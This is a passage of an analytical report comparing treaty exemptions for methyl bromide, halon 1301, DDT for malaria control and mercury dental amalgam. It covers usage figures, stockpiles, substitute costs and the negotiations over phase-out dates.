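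Some users kept their exemptions for many years. Australia's exemption stayed between 29 and 31 tonnes from 2014 to 2023, and Canada's stayed at 5.261 tonnes for six years. The Canadian tonnage went to a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, where the provincial government accepted only mixtures containing methyl bromide for disinfecting soil because it was worried about groundwater. A yearly review of the exemption could not change that provincial restriction. Canada eventually began to reduce its requests, and in June 2025 its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting but kept it for quarantine, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

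Quarantine and pre-shipment use has fallen much less than critical use. Countries reported about 8,000 tonnes for 2024, slightly more than the 7,968 tonnes of 2023. TEAP puts the decline over the past few years at about 20 per cent, which implies an earlier level of around 10,000 tonnes. The critical-use exemption was larger than either amount in 2005, but by 2024 quarantine and pre-shipment use was about 2,000 times what the parties allowed for critical uses.

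Both series have weaknesses. The critical-use figures show permitted amounts, and some users may still be drawing on old stocks, which TEAP guessed in its 2024 evaluation to be about 1,000 tonnes. Researchers have also found unexplained emissions in China of some 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. Several countries made errors in reporting their quarantine use. But atmospheric measurements broadly agree with the reported trends. The concentration of methyl bromide fell as farmers gave it up and has barely fallen since 2019.

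### How much of the difference is due to the cap

The two groups of users started from different positions. Farmers could replace methyl bromide with other fumigants or steam, graft plants onto resistant roots, or grow them without soil. Developing countries had replaced 91.5 per cent of their controlled uses by the 2015 deadline, largely through internationally funded projects, so the critical-use process only had to cover the remainder.

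Exporters have less freedom to switch treatments. India requires methyl bromide fumigation of logs from Uruguay before shipping, so a Uruguayan exporter cannot use another treatment, however well it works, unless India agrees. China has agreed to phosphine for logs from New Zealand, and TEAP estimates that treating them in ships' holds during the voyage replaces about 2,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year. A failed quarantine treatment can also let a pest into a country that never had it, whereas a grower whose soil fumigation fails loses part of a crop.

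These differences may not account for most of the gap, because some quarantine and pre-shipment uses have substitutes. Pre-shipment treatment uses about 3,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year, and virtually all of that use has effective alternatives, according to TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026). Exporters must still meet official requirements, but a lack of workable substitutes no longer explains why they use methyl bromide. TEAP has suggested that the parties consider limiting the exemption for pre-shipment use.

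Nursery soil allows a closer comparison. The United States is the only country that classes the fumigation of soil for nursery plants as quarantine treatment. Other countries treated it as an ordinary controlled use and ended it through the critical-use process. American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes under the quarantine exemption, according to figures TEAP published in 2009, when the country's entire critical-use allowance was 4,262 tonnes. TEAP believes that the amount has since fallen but has no accurate data. The comparison is imperfect because nurseries may be difficult to convert under any exemption, and Canada's strawberry nursery was among the last critical users anywhere. Still, this kind of use continued only where it was not capped. The comparison also suggests that when one exemption is capped and another is not, users have a reason to seek classification under the uncapped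 one.

A use that the Montreal Protocol does not cap can still shrink if national rules restrict it. New Zealand reported using 857 tonnes of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment in 2021 and 26 tonnes in 2024. It had tightened its limit on methyl bromide in the air from 5 to 1 part per million, which led fumigators to capture the gas after use and doubled the cost of treatment. Stripping the bark from logs then became competitive, and exporters also used more phosphine. Some of the use moved abroad, however, because some logs are now fumigated with methyl bromide on arrival in India. Supply may also tighten, since the only American producer plans to stop making the chemical at the end of 2026.

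### Halons: living on old stock

The United States ended the production and import of halons in 1994, according to EPA's *Fire Suppression and Explosion Protection*. On the advice of TEAP, the parties granted no exemptions for that year, so users in developed countries had to rely on stockpiled and recycled gas. Production for fire protection stopped worldwide in 2010, according to *The importance of continuing to carefully manage the world’s existing halon resources*, an industry leaflet.

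Aircraft still depend on one of these gases, halon 1301, to put out fires in engines and cargo compartments. In a 2025 paper for ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, aerospace manufacturers said the halon they use for cargo compartments is recycled from existing stocks. Airlines can use it without the parties' permission or an annual cap, but the stock is finite.

Most of the world's halon 1301 is not for sale. It sits in installed systems, or in reserves that armed forces and other owners keep for themselves. Japan alone has about half of it. When a system leaks, or discharges because of a fire or a false alarm, its owner usually refills it from the part of the stock that is still available. The installed quantity therefore changes little and the available part absorbs the losses. Between 2015 and 2022 the total fell by 18 per cent and the available part by 51 per cent, on the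 estimates that TEAP has published over the years:

| Year of estimate | Total stock (tonnes) | Available stock (tonnes) | Expected to run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | about 31,000 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

The stock will last for roughly the amount available divided by what users draw from it each year. From 2015 to 2022 the available stock fell by about 1,100 tonnes a year. At that pace, the 7,620 tonnes left in 2022 would last until about 2029, close to the earliest date TEAP gave at the time.

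For the 2026 estimate, TEAP's fire committee assigned a loss rate to each group of users, checked that the losses added up to its estimate of recent global emissions, and calculated the remaining stock year by year. In a middle case, aircraft contain 2,476 tonnes and lose 12.1 per cent of it annually, and the available stock runs out in 2035. Opening the reserves delays this by only a year. The committee ran 20 scenarios, discarded those with implausible losses, and settled on a run-out date of 2035, give or take four years.

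New sources are unlikely to change the date much. An earlier study had suggested that old ships could yield 200 to 300 tonnes of halon 1301 a year, but shipbreakers in Bangladesh and India reported 22 tonnes over three years. Halon is now so valuable that owners often remove the cylinders before scrapping a ship, to use on their other ships, and thieves take some of the rest.

Aircraft designs now in production will need halon 1301 for at least another 50 years, far beyond any of these dates. The prospect of running out should push manufacturers towards a substitute, and regulators could act where one was ready. In Britain, pilots had to remove hand-held halon extinguishers from aircraft cabins by the end of 2025, according to AOPA UK, an association of aircraft owners. Replacing halon in cargo compartments has been harder. ICAO had barred it from the cargo compartments of completely new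 designs from 2024, but dropped the rule in 2025 because possible restrictions on PFAS had put the replacements in doubt, according to TEAP's *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025).

The main candidate is a blend of carbon dioxide and the chemical 2-BTP. American regulators have listed the blend as acceptable under certain conditions, but by May 2026 no aircraft manufacturer had approved it. Delegates at treaty talks in July 2026 welcomed the approval of 2-BTP by some countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Planet in space* (2026). A draft opinion on the EU's PFAS restriction proposed a twelve-year grace period for 2-BTP in hand-held extinguishers but none for the cargo blend.

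ICAO's member states have therefore raised the possibility of an essential-use nomination, which would allow production of new halon 1301 for cargo compartments. TEAP expects such a request to fail in the near term because usable stocks still exist, as they did when requests failed in 1993 and 1994. Each government would also have to state how much it needs in a given year, which few if any could do for aircraft maintained all over the world. Unlike farmers, who had to defend their use of methyl bromide every year from the start, aircraft manufacturers may not have to defend their use of halon until the stock is nearly gone. By then, thousands more aircraft will depend on it.

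## DDT for malaria control

The Stockholm Convention treats malaria control as an acceptable purpose for DDT, so this use has no end date. It also has no cap, like quarantine use of methyl bromide. Yet world use fell by 94 per cent between 2008 and 2023, according to *DDT*, a review by van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues (2025), most of whom sit on the treaty's expert group. India accounts for most of the recent decline. South Africa and Zimbabwe still spray DDT, mainly because newer insecticides cost more and mosquitoes may become resistant to them.

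### Why DDT suited indoor spraying

Mosquitoes pass the malaria parasite from person to person. There were an estimated 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, and most of the victims were African children, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania* (2026). Many of these mosquitoes rest on the walls and ceilings of houses. In indoor residual spraying, workers coat those surfaces with an insecticide that kills mosquitoes when they settle there. DDT was cheap and effective, and it stayed active on walls long enough that workers did not have to respray often.

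DDT's persistence is also its main hazard. It spreads widely, builds up in body fat and does lasting harm to people and wildlife. UNEP reports higher concentrations of DDT in air and human milk than of any other persistent organic pollutant, though levels have dropped markedly in countries that regulated it. *Collective Action against DDT*, a page from the joint secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, mentions links to cancer and reproductive harm.

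In 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that exposure to DDT in some areas exceeded levels of potential concern, particularly for unborn children, breastfed infants and spray workers. Young children are also the people most likely to die of malaria, so a health ministry has to weigh the danger DDT poses to them against the danger of malaria. CFC inhalers did not present asthma patients with a similar trade-off, because CFCs did not harm the person using the inhaler.

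### What the convention requires

Under Annex B of the Stockholm Convention, a country may make or use DDT only after telling the secretariat that it intends to, and the secretariat then lists the country in a public DDT Register. The country must restrict DDT to controlling disease-carrying insects and follow WHO's guidelines. It must also lack "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives".

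This last condition resembles part of the Montreal Protocol's 1992 test, but each government decides for itself whether it meets the condition. A country that is not on the register and decides it needs DDT notifies the secretariat and WHO. The secretariat must then add the country "forthwith", without a committee examining the case first. WHO, however, regards DDT as a last resort and expects governments to compare every other option before choosing it.

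Under the treaty, countries that use DDT must report every three years how much they use and under what conditions. However, the secretariat now collects this information for two-year periods, and the form for 2024 and 2025 was due on 30 June 2026, according to the Stockholm Convention's *DDT Questionnaires* page. At least every three years, the parties also evaluate with WHO whether the world still needs DDT, with advice from an expert group set up in 2005.

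### Who is still on the register

Since 2004, 21 countries have joined the register and eight have left it. The Stockholm Convention's *Acceptable Purposes* page lists the 13 that remain. Only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe used DDT in 2023. The table shows each country's last reported use and what van den Berg and colleagues found about its plans.

| Country | Last reported use | Position |
|---|---|---|
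| India | 2023 | Planned to stop using it in 2025 |
| South Africa | 2023 | Wants to stop once alternatives are affordable and available |
| Zimbabwe | 2023 | Has no plan to stop, but intends to make DDT the last option |
| Namibia | 2020 | Is changing its policy to end use |
| Zambia | 2020 | Has stopped; policy change pending |
| Botswana | 2018 | Has reportedly switched; no formal decision |
| Eswatini | 2015 | Keeps DDT for emergencies |
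| Eritrea | 2012 | Plans unknown |
| Mauritius | 2010 | Keeps 5 tonnes for emergencies; considering withdrawal |
| Ethiopia | 2009 | Plans to withdraw |
| Uganda | 2008 | Keeps the option as a last resort |
| Senegal | Before 2004 | Decision on withdrawal pending |
| Micronesia | Before 2004 | Plans unknown |

The register does not reliably show who uses DDT. Ethiopia is still listed as making and spraying it, although it banned DDT in 2010. The Gambia reported using DDT from 2009 to 2011 without ever registering. Uganda sprayed two districts for one season in 2008 before its High Court stopped the programme. The court's order was later lifted, but Uganda never resumed spraying and has no stocks.

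Some countries stay on the register in case they need DDT again. Botswana wrote in 2004 that it had stopped using DDT six years earlier, partly because it could not get good-quality supplies and partly because householders complained about stains on their walls. It reserved the right to resume use if *Anopheles funestus*, a particularly dangerous mosquito, invaded. It did resume use, and last reported using DDT in 2018. Mauritius has eliminated malaria but keeps its emergency stock in case the disease returns, though the old powder may have weakened.

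In 2022 the expert group began consulting the registered countries one by one about their remaining need for DDT. Five have withdrawn from the register: Madagascar, the Marshall Islands and Yemen in 2023, and Venezuela and Mozambique in 2024. None of the five had reported using DDT since 2015, and four had not used it since 2004 or earlier, so their withdrawals brought the register up to date without reducing the amount of DDT sprayed. Van den Berg and colleagues argue that the phase-out would have gone faster if the consultations had started sooner. They may be right, since the group also learns from them what help a country needs before it can switch. However, eight of the paper's ten authors belong to the group that held the consultations.

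### Most of the decline was in India

World DDT use peaked at 6,170 tonnes in 2008, four years after the treaty took effect. It dropped to 3,441 tonnes in 2009 and then declined gradually to 369 tonnes in 2023, or 6 per cent of the peak. Because the peak came after the restrictions had begun, this figure is not quite the share of earlier use that remained after the restrictions.

Part of the sharp drop between 2008 and 2009 may be due to a change in data source, because the figures up to 2008 come from WHO and the later ones from the treaty's expert group. But Ethiopia, which used 1,445 tonnes in 2008, switched to another insecticide in 2009, which could explain about half of the drop. On the expert group's figures alone, DDT use fell by 89 per cent between 2009 and 2023.

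DDT production also declined slowly at first. *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (Van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen, 2017) puts it at 5,144 tonnes in 2001 and 3,491 tonnes in 2014, a fall of 32 per cent. By 2023 it had fallen a further 91 per cent, to 309 tonnes.

India, long by far the largest user of DDT, accounts for most of the decline in world use since 2015. Other countries' combined use is much smaller but has barely changed in recent years. Zimbabwe averaged 158 tonnes a year from 2018 to 2023, more than two-fifths of world use in 2023. World use could therefore keep falling until India stops using DDT and then level off.

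### Resistance, new products and less spraying

Insects that survive an insecticide pass on their resistance, so a chemical that kills almost every mosquito in one decade may kill few in the next. Ethiopia stopped using DDT after finding resistance in its main malaria mosquito. India used DDT until 2016 against the sandflies that spread visceral leishmaniasis, another parasitic disease, and switched to a different insecticide when the sandflies became highly resistant. Namibia began moving away from DDT in 2020 for the same reason. These governments would have had to replace DDT even without a treaty. Most malaria mosquitoes in southern Africa, however, are still susceptible to DDT, which helps explain why the last users are there.

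Insecticide resistance can also prolong the use of DDT. Mosquitoes that become resistant to one insecticide usually resist its whole chemical class, so programmes try to alternate between classes or use different ones in different places. South Africa and Zimbabwe keep DDT partly for this purpose. The strategy fails where resistance to DDT also protects mosquitoes against pyrethroids, the class that most programmes adopted in its place. Researchers also have little evidence about which way of alternating works best.

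Health ministries have more products to choose from than they did when the treaty began. WHO checks insecticides for safety, effectiveness and manufacturing quality, and the number of active ingredients it has passed for indoor spraying rose from five in 2004 to ten in 2024. Several belong to classes that became available only after 2017. The number of insecticide-treated bed net products grew even faster, from two to 27. Older nets contained only pyrethroids, but by 2024, 77 per cent of nets delivered worldwide contained a second insecticide or a chemical that weakens mosquitoes' resistance. In some countries, nets also cost considerably less per person protected than spraying.

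India distributed more bed nets, sprayed other insecticides and, in cities, killed mosquito larvae in standing water. Malaria control improved, and the government supported phasing out DDT. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, helped pay for the state-owned DDT manufacturer to develop other products. It is difficult to say how much the treaty contributed, but it did bring money to the one company whose business depended on DDT.

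DDT use probably fell partly because indoor spraying with all insecticides declined. Spraying protected 5.3 per cent of the people at risk of malaria in 2010 but only 1.6 per cent in 2023, largely because budgets did not keep up with rising costs. Where a government stopped spraying a district and provided no nets, nothing replaced the DDT.

### What it costs to switch

The best cost figures come from the US President's Malaria Initiative, an aid programme that paid for spraying in 13 African countries. In 2022 its spraying cost $7.69 for each person protected, of which $1.96 (25.5 per cent) went on the newer insecticides.

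Van den Berg and colleagues estimate that the newer insecticides cost between 2.2 and 4.3 times as much as DDT. If all other costs stayed the same, DDT for one person would have cost between $0.46 ($1.96 / 4.3) and $0.89 ($1.96 / 2.2).

| | DDT, if newer products cost 2.2 times as much | DDT, if newer products cost 4.3 times as much | Newer insecticides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide | $0.89 | $0.46 | $1.96 |
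| Everything else | $5.73 | $5.73 | $5.73 |
| Total per person | $6.62 | $6.19 | $7.69 |

A programme that switches from DDT pays about 16 to 24 per cent ($1.07 to $1.50) more per person. With a fixed budget, it could protect 14 to 20 per cent fewer people. South Africa funds all its own spraying, and malaria competes with its other health programmes for money, so even this small extra cost per person is a serious obstacle.

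The calculation may overstate the difference in places with a long malaria season, because the newer products generally last a long time on walls and teams may need to spray less often. The calculation also leaves out indirect costs, such as any harm DDT does to health, and nobody has yet published a full comparison that includes them.

Pyrethroids cost about half as much as DDT, so a government that cares only about price would choose pyrethroids if local mosquitoes were still susceptible to them. DDT has a cost advantage mainly where pyrethroids no longer work, as in South Africa in the late 1990s.

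### KwaZulu-Natal

South Africa stopped using DDT in 1996. The Mail & Guardian (2002), a South African newspaper, attributed the decision to pressure from the Poison Working Group, a coalition of a wildlife trust and agrochemical companies. The government switched to pyrethroids, which cost more than DDT at the time. The country recorded 11,000 malaria cases in 1996, 22,000 in 1997 and 62,000 in 2000.

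KwaZulu-Natal, which borders Mozambique, was the worst-affected province. Duffy and Mutabingwa (2005) report in *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa* that cases there rose from about 600 in 1991–92 to more than 30,000 in 1999–2000. A later study, *High levels of imported asymptomatic malaria but limited local transmission in KwaZulu-Natal*, gives more than 40,000 cases and over 300 deaths for 2000.

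*Anopheles funestus*, the mosquito that Botswana feared, strongly prefers to bite people. South Africa eradicated it with DDT in the 1950s, and researchers recorded it there only once in the following 50 years, according to *Pyrethroid resistance in southern African Anopheles funestus extends to Likoma Island*. In 1999–2000 they found it again in northern KwaZulu-Natal, and it was resistant to both pyrethroids and carbamates, another common class of insecticide.

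In March 2000 KwaZulu-Natal resumed spraying DDT in traditional houses but kept using pyrethroids in western-style ones (*KwaZulu–Natal's Successful Fight against Malaria*, 2005). Malaria cases in the province fell by more than 99 per cent over the next three years. Across South Africa they fell from 64,868 in 2000 to 7,754 in 2005, according to health ministry figures in SouthAfrica.info's *WHO follows SA's lead on DDT*.

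The withdrawal and return of DDT may not fully explain the epidemic's start and end, because malaria treatment changed in the same years. The province's standard drug, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, remained effective until 1996, according to *Assessment of the therapeutic efficacy of artemether-lumefantrine*, and then resistance to it spread among the parasites. In *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden*, Barnes and colleagues (2005) date the start of the rise in cases to 1995, the year before South Africa stopped using DDT. They name both the resistant mosquito and the failing drug as main causes. Clinics also introduced rapid malaria tests in 1996, so case numbers from before and after that year may not be fully comparable.

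The recovery is just as hard to attribute to DDT alone. Spraying began across the border in southern Mozambique in October 2000. In January 2001 KwaZulu-Natal replaced the failing drug with artemether-lumefantrine, which cured 99 per cent of patients in one study. Malaria-related outpatient cases fell by 85 per cent that year, according to *Impact of the large-scale deployment of artemether/lumefantrine on the malaria disease burden*. Malaria in the province peaks between January and May, so the first full season after DDT returned was also the first with the new drug.

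The mosquitoes provide clearer evidence of DDT's effect. Maharaj, Sharp and Mthembu (2005) concluded that DDT had reduced cases and eliminated *Anopheles funestus* from the province. Treating patients with a drug could not have eliminated the mosquito, although the spraying in Mozambique may have contributed. DDT probably made a substantial difference, but nobody can say how much of the 99 per cent it accounts for.

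The episode also shows a weakness in any test based on whether an alternative exists. In 1996 pyrethroids were on sale, the government could afford them and they killed the mosquitoes then found in South Africa, so DDT would probably have failed such a test. Within four years a resistant mosquito had arrived and pyrethroids were no longer enough. The parties did not face this risk with CFC inhalers, because a substitute propellant does not become less effective as more people use it.

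DDT could fail in the same way. Maharaj and colleagues warned in 2005 that emerging resistance threatened the province's reliance on it, and van den Berg and colleagues see signs of resistance across southern Africa. South Africa still sprays DDT on mud and unplastered walls, but its trials of newer insecticides have had promising results.

### One factory

All the DDT made today comes from one factory at Rasayani in Maharashtra, India. It belongs to HIL (India) Limited, a state-owned company that had a second DDT plant in Kerala until 2018. China also made DDT for disease control before 2008.

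India said in November 2024 that it had stopped making DDT for its own use mid-year and now produced it only for export. It also planned to stop spraying DDT at home from April 2025. At the 2025 conference of the parties, India said that production had stopped in 2023–2024 and that it now only exported DDT to meet other countries' needs (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025, *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*). The two statements leave some doubt about whether India is exporting newly made DDT or existing stock.

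HIL has largely switched from DDT to bed nets and a bacterial product that kills mosquito larvae. Its remaining DDT customers are a few African countries, such as South Africa and Zimbabwe, and India has asked how long it needs to keep the plant open for them. Those countries cannot say with confidence, because their need depends on prices, budgets and which insecticides their mosquitoes resist. If HIL closes the plant, they will have only their existing stocks, even if the register still allows them to use DDT. The Chemical Industries Association fears that essential uses of PFAS will lose their supply in the same way.

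The factory also matters to countries that stay on the register in case of an emergency. Legally, they would lose little by withdrawing, because the secretariat would have to put them back as soon as they asked. Getting DDT at short notice would be harder than rejoining the register. Uganda and Senegal have no DDT in stock, so their emergency plans depend on someone still making or selling it.

### The dispute over an end date

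The parties have argued about an end date for years. At their fifth conference in 2011, the European Union wanted a timeline for ending DDT use, but the African group and India refused. Africa Fighting Malaria, a group that campaigned for DDT, accused the EU of demanding a timeline while proposing to cut funding for alternatives. The parties instead concluded that countries relying on DDT might need to continue using it until suitable and cost-effective alternatives were available to them.

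Countries' own end dates for DDT use have also been unreliable. Mozambique stated in the register that it planned to use DDT from 2005 to 2008, but it last used it in 2015. At the 2025 conference, Zambia, speaking for the African region, said that several African countries could not phase out DDT by 2025. South Africa and Botswana asked for exemptions until workable alternatives were in use.

Other delegates saw less need for DDT. Brazil said it had found alternatives for malaria and that continued use was unnecessary, and the Maldives had managed without DDT since banning it in the 1990s. Two environmental organisations pointed out that the convention had listed DDT as long ago as 2001 and that DDT was still a danger to public health. The Pesticide Action Network asked for more research and money for non-chemical methods.

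A fixed end date would have practical advantages. HIL would know when to close its plant, governments would have a reason to register new insecticides sooner, and makers of those insecticides could plan for the extra demand. Fixed dates helped end the use of CFCs in inhalers, but regulators had approved replacements first. If a government gives up DDT and the alternative fails, people may die of malaria, as KwaZulu-Natal had reason to fear in 2000.

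The case for setting an end date for DDT is stronger now than it was in 2011, because more classes of insecticide are available. The remaining objection is largely about money, and donors could solve a funding problem more easily than a technical one. At $1.07 to $1.50 per person, replacing DDT for a million people would cost between $1.1 million and $1.5 million a year. Without that money, the poorest programmes would have to either spray fewer houses or break the rule by using DDT after the end date.

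In 2025 the parties again set no date, but they described the need more narrowly than before. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), they concluded that using DDT against malaria was "justified only in a few specific settings" and encouraged users to adopt other sprays and nets. They will review the question in 2027. To prepare, the expert group scheduled a meeting in Geneva for 14–16 September 2026. The agenda included possible phase-out plans for the countries still on the register, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT* page.

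Money for malaria control was short even before the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025. In 2023 the world spent $4 billion on controlling and eliminating malaria, less than half of the $8.3 billion needed to stay on course for WHO's targets. UNEP told the 2025 conference that it had received no new contributions for its plan to develop alternatives to DDT. Van den Berg and colleagues warn that the American cuts could make it harder for some countries to afford the newer insecticides. Governments might then keep using DDT for longer. Or they might spray fewer houses, as many have done since 2010, which would further reduce DDT use but expose more people to malaria.

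## Mercury dental fillings

Dentists have filled decayed teeth with amalgam, a mixture of liquid mercury and other metals, for more than 150 years. In November 2025 the parties to the Minamata Convention, the 2013 treaty on mercury, agreed to end the manufacture, import and export of amalgam in 2034, except where a dentist considers it necessary for the patient. Each dentist makes that decision for one patient at a time, whereas a government decides for its whole country whether to keep DDT. The amalgam exemption has no quantity limit or end date.

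### Mercury in the mouth and in the environment

Amalgam is about half mercury. *Neurobehavioral Effects of Dental Amalgam in Children* (DeRouen, Martin and colleagues, 2006) reports that for most of amalgam's history people believed the mercury stayed in the filling once it had set, but sensitive instruments have shown that chewing releases some of it as vapour. Dental staff are also exposed to mercury at work.

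Two randomised trials published in 2006 tested whether amalgam harms children by giving some children amalgam fillings and others composite resin, a tooth-coloured plastic. DeRouen and colleagues followed 507 children in Lisbon for seven years and found no significant difference in neurobehavioural tests. The other trial, in New England, lasted five years and found no significant difference in IQ, memory or kidney function. In that trial, IQ rose one point more in the amalgam group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.6 points less to 2.5 points more. A large loss of IQ is therefore unlikely, but the trial cannot rule out a very small one.

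The trials leave some questions open. *What's in Your Teeth Doesn't Affect Your Brain*, in Psychiatric News, notes that damage might appear only later in life and that resin might have harmful effects of its own that the researchers could not measure. Because both trials compared amalgam with resin, similar harm from the two materials would not have shown up. The trials also did not test exposure before birth, although mothers can pass mercury to their children through the placenta. Still, *The long-term oral health consequences of an amalgam phase-out* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a Canadian health technology assessment and a review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, both found no clinically important difference in safety for patients or dental staff.

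The environmental hazard is a stronger reason to ban amalgam. Mercury escapes in dental waste and when bodies with fillings are cremated, then travels long distances and builds up in living things. An average filling contains about 0.6 grams of mercury, enough to make 100,000 litres of water unsafe to drink, according to WHO figures in Global Health NOW's *Movement to Phase-Out Mercury in Dental Fillings Notches a Win*. That is a worst case, since it assumes all the mercury reaches the water.

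German dental chairs have had devices that catch amalgam waste since the 1990s, and a patient leaflet from the dental publisher Spitta (2025) concludes that amalgam poses no environmental danger in Germany. But those devices do not catch the mercury released by crematoria, which Global Health NOW describes as the main route into the environment. People keep their old fillings after a ban, so crematoria will go on releasing mercury from them. The Canadian assessment judged the environmental effect of amalgam to be small, while other reviews consider it a concern. The environmental effect of resin fillings is unknown.

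### How the substitutes compare

A dentist packs amalgam firmly into the cavity, and it expands slightly as it sets, which helps close gaps. Composite resin, the main substitute, shrinks as it sets. The dentist has to keep the tooth dry, ideally with a rubber sheet, and apply a bonding agent before adding the resin, usually in layers, and hardening it with a lamp. Saliva or a badly hardened layer can leave a gap where decay starts again. Glass ionomer cement, another substitute, needs no bonding agent or lamp, but it is weaker and does not suit chewing surfaces. Adding resin to the cement makes it stronger.

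Cochrane's *What are the benefits, risks and costs of different materials used for fillings* summarises the latest systematic evidence, a July 2026 overview of 14 reviews covering 57 studies of permanent back teeth. All the results below have low certainty.

| Comparison | Difference in failure rate | Fillings studied |
|---|---|---|
| Resin and amalgam | 7 percentage points higher with resin | 3,010, over 5–7 years |
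| Resin and glass ionomer | 7 points lower with resin, possibly by chance | 60, over 10 years |
| Resin-modified and plain glass ionomer, non-load-bearing fillings | 19 points lower with the modified version | 50, over 2 years |
| Resin-modified and plain glass ionomer, load-bearing fillings | 71 points lower with the modified version | 38, over 2 years |

The studies behind the first result began recruiting in the late 1990s. Almost 15 per cent of their resin fillings failed, which implies a failure rate of about 8 per cent for amalgam. In more recent studies, only about 5 per cent of resin fillings failed, because the materials have improved and dentists have more practice with them.

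The two figures come from different patients, so they don't show that resin now outlasts amalgam. According to Bailey, most of the older data came from children, who are often at high risk of decay, whereas resin trials usually have experts filling simple cavities without time pressure. Only about a tenth of the studies in the Cochrane overview took place in general practice. It is therefore still uncertain how often modern resin fails when ordinary dentists place it under time pressure.

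The overview found no usable data comparing failures of glass ionomer and amalgam. *Treatment options for large posterior restorations*, an earlier analysis of large fillings, found that glass ionomer failed significantly more often than amalgam or resin, whose failure rates did not differ significantly.

Evidence is also missing for the patients who may need amalgam most. Some people with disabilities cannot keep still long enough for a dentist to place resin properly, but Lewis, Walsh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Mercury-free restoration materials* that none of the studies included people with special needs. The remaining evidence comes from dentists' own reports. In a survey of more than 1,500 British clinicians that Bailey cites, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in placing resin when a patient could not cooperate well, compared with 7 per cent for amalgam. For cavities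 below the gum line, the figures were 51 per cent for resin and 4 per cent for amalgam.

Resin fillings take longer to place than amalgam and cost more in most countries. After Norway gave up amalgam, resin fillings cost 33 to 50 per cent more, an average of €51 per filling, and adult patients generally paid the difference. The Canadian assessment found that amalgam lasted longer and cost less overall, but it relied on the older trials.

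In England and Wales, the National Health Service (NHS) pays dentists the same for amalgam and resin fillings, so they aren't paid for the extra time resin takes. The fees are also low. In a 2019 study, the same course of treatment, including two fillings, cost €72 in England and an average of €307 in the other countries studied. British dental students train mostly on resin, then place more amalgam when they start work in the NHS.

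This means the need for amalgam depends partly on how a health service pays for fillings. British clinicians who placed mostly resin in back teeth were the most likely to report few complications with it. Dentists who rarely use resin get little practice with it, so they have good reason to judge amalgam necessary in a difficult case.

### From nine measures to an end date

The 2013 treaty allowed dentists to keep using amalgam but required each party to adopt at least two of nine measures to reduce its use. The measures included preventing tooth decay, training dentists in alternatives, discouraging insurance that favoured amalgam, and allowing it only in capsules. A government could comply by promoting dental health and funding research, without changing which filling materials dentists used. In *ZMWG Views on Mercury Use in Dental Amalgam* (2013), the Zero Mercury Working Group, an international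 campaign coalition, called for an end date for amalgam and accepted the weaker measures only as a step towards one.

In 2022 the parties to the Minamata Convention tightened its rules, requiring countries to stop dentists from using mercury in bulk and to exclude or advise against amalgam for milk teeth, children under 15, and pregnant or breastfeeding women. Dentists could still use amalgam in these cases if they considered it necessary. In 2023 the parties required countries that still used amalgam to submit a plan or progress report every four years.

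African countries had proposed an end date of 2030 for dental amalgam, and the parties postponed the question to their 2025 meeting. The Minamata Convention on Mercury's *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) reprints the draft entry, which consisted of the words "Dental amalgam" and the date, with no exception for dentists.

The United States, which had reversed its earlier position, supported the proposal, as did the EU, Brazil and WHO. The United Kingdom, Iran and Singapore worried about the cost of substitutes to their national dental programmes, and India said that the substitutes were expensive and their quality was poorly controlled. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Conference of the Parties to the Minamata Convention* (2025), all but two parties in the negotiating group wanted 2030. One held out for 2034, and the other wanted no date but gave way, so the group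 settled on 2034.

The FDI World Dental Federation, which represents dental associations in more than 130 countries, had asked for a date no earlier than 2035. In *COP6 decision on dental amalgam secures an equity-focused, patient-centred approach* (2025), it credits its own lobbying and that of dental researchers for the later date and the exception. The federation may well have influenced governments, but the date also depended on one party that refused to change its position.

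### How exempt dentists could still obtain amalgam

Companies may still make, export and import dental amalgam after 2034 for patients whose dentists consider it necessary, because the parties wrote this exception into the definition of the banned product. The entry in the Minamata Convention on Mercury's *Decision MC-6/3* (2025) covers dental amalgam "except for when its use is considered necessary by the dental practitioner". Article 4 of the treaty, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2017) reprints, bans the manufacture and trade of listed products after their end dates "except where an exclusion is specified". Companies can also obtain the mercury, because Article 3 lets countries export it for any use the treaty allows if the importing country consents in writing.

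Legally, this is closer to a carve-out than an essential-use exemption, because the trade ban does not cover amalgam for these patients and governments do not have to apply. The dentist makes the assessment later, when treating the patient. This makes the ban hard to enforce at a border, since customs officers cannot know which patients will receive the capsules in a shipment, and the decision gives no method for estimating how many an importer may bring in. The treaty also does not require any company to keep making amalgam, so a small market might lose its supply, as DDT users may.

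Countries can also keep amalgam temporarily by registering under Article 6 for an exemption from the end date. The exemption would allow all amalgam fillings until 2039, and the other parties can extend it once, to 2044 at the latest. They extended exemptions for other mercury products at the 2025 meeting. Separately, a party can declare that amendments bind it only after it has ratified them, according to a United Nations (2024) notice.

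The dentists' exception has no such limit. The parties will review the need for it at their twelfth conference, which should fall in 2037 if they keep meeting every two years. The exception will remain in force unless they agree to remove it.

### What counts as necessary

The EU had already adopted a similar exemption when it banned amalgam from January 2025. Its *Regulation (EU) 2024/1849* (2024) uses stricter wording than the treaty and requires more data.

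| | Minamata Convention | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Dentist considers amalgam necessary for the patient's needs | Dentist deems it strictly necessary for specific medical needs |
| Cap on quantity | None | None |
| Quantity reports | No specific requirement in the decision | Yearly, from importers and manufacturers |
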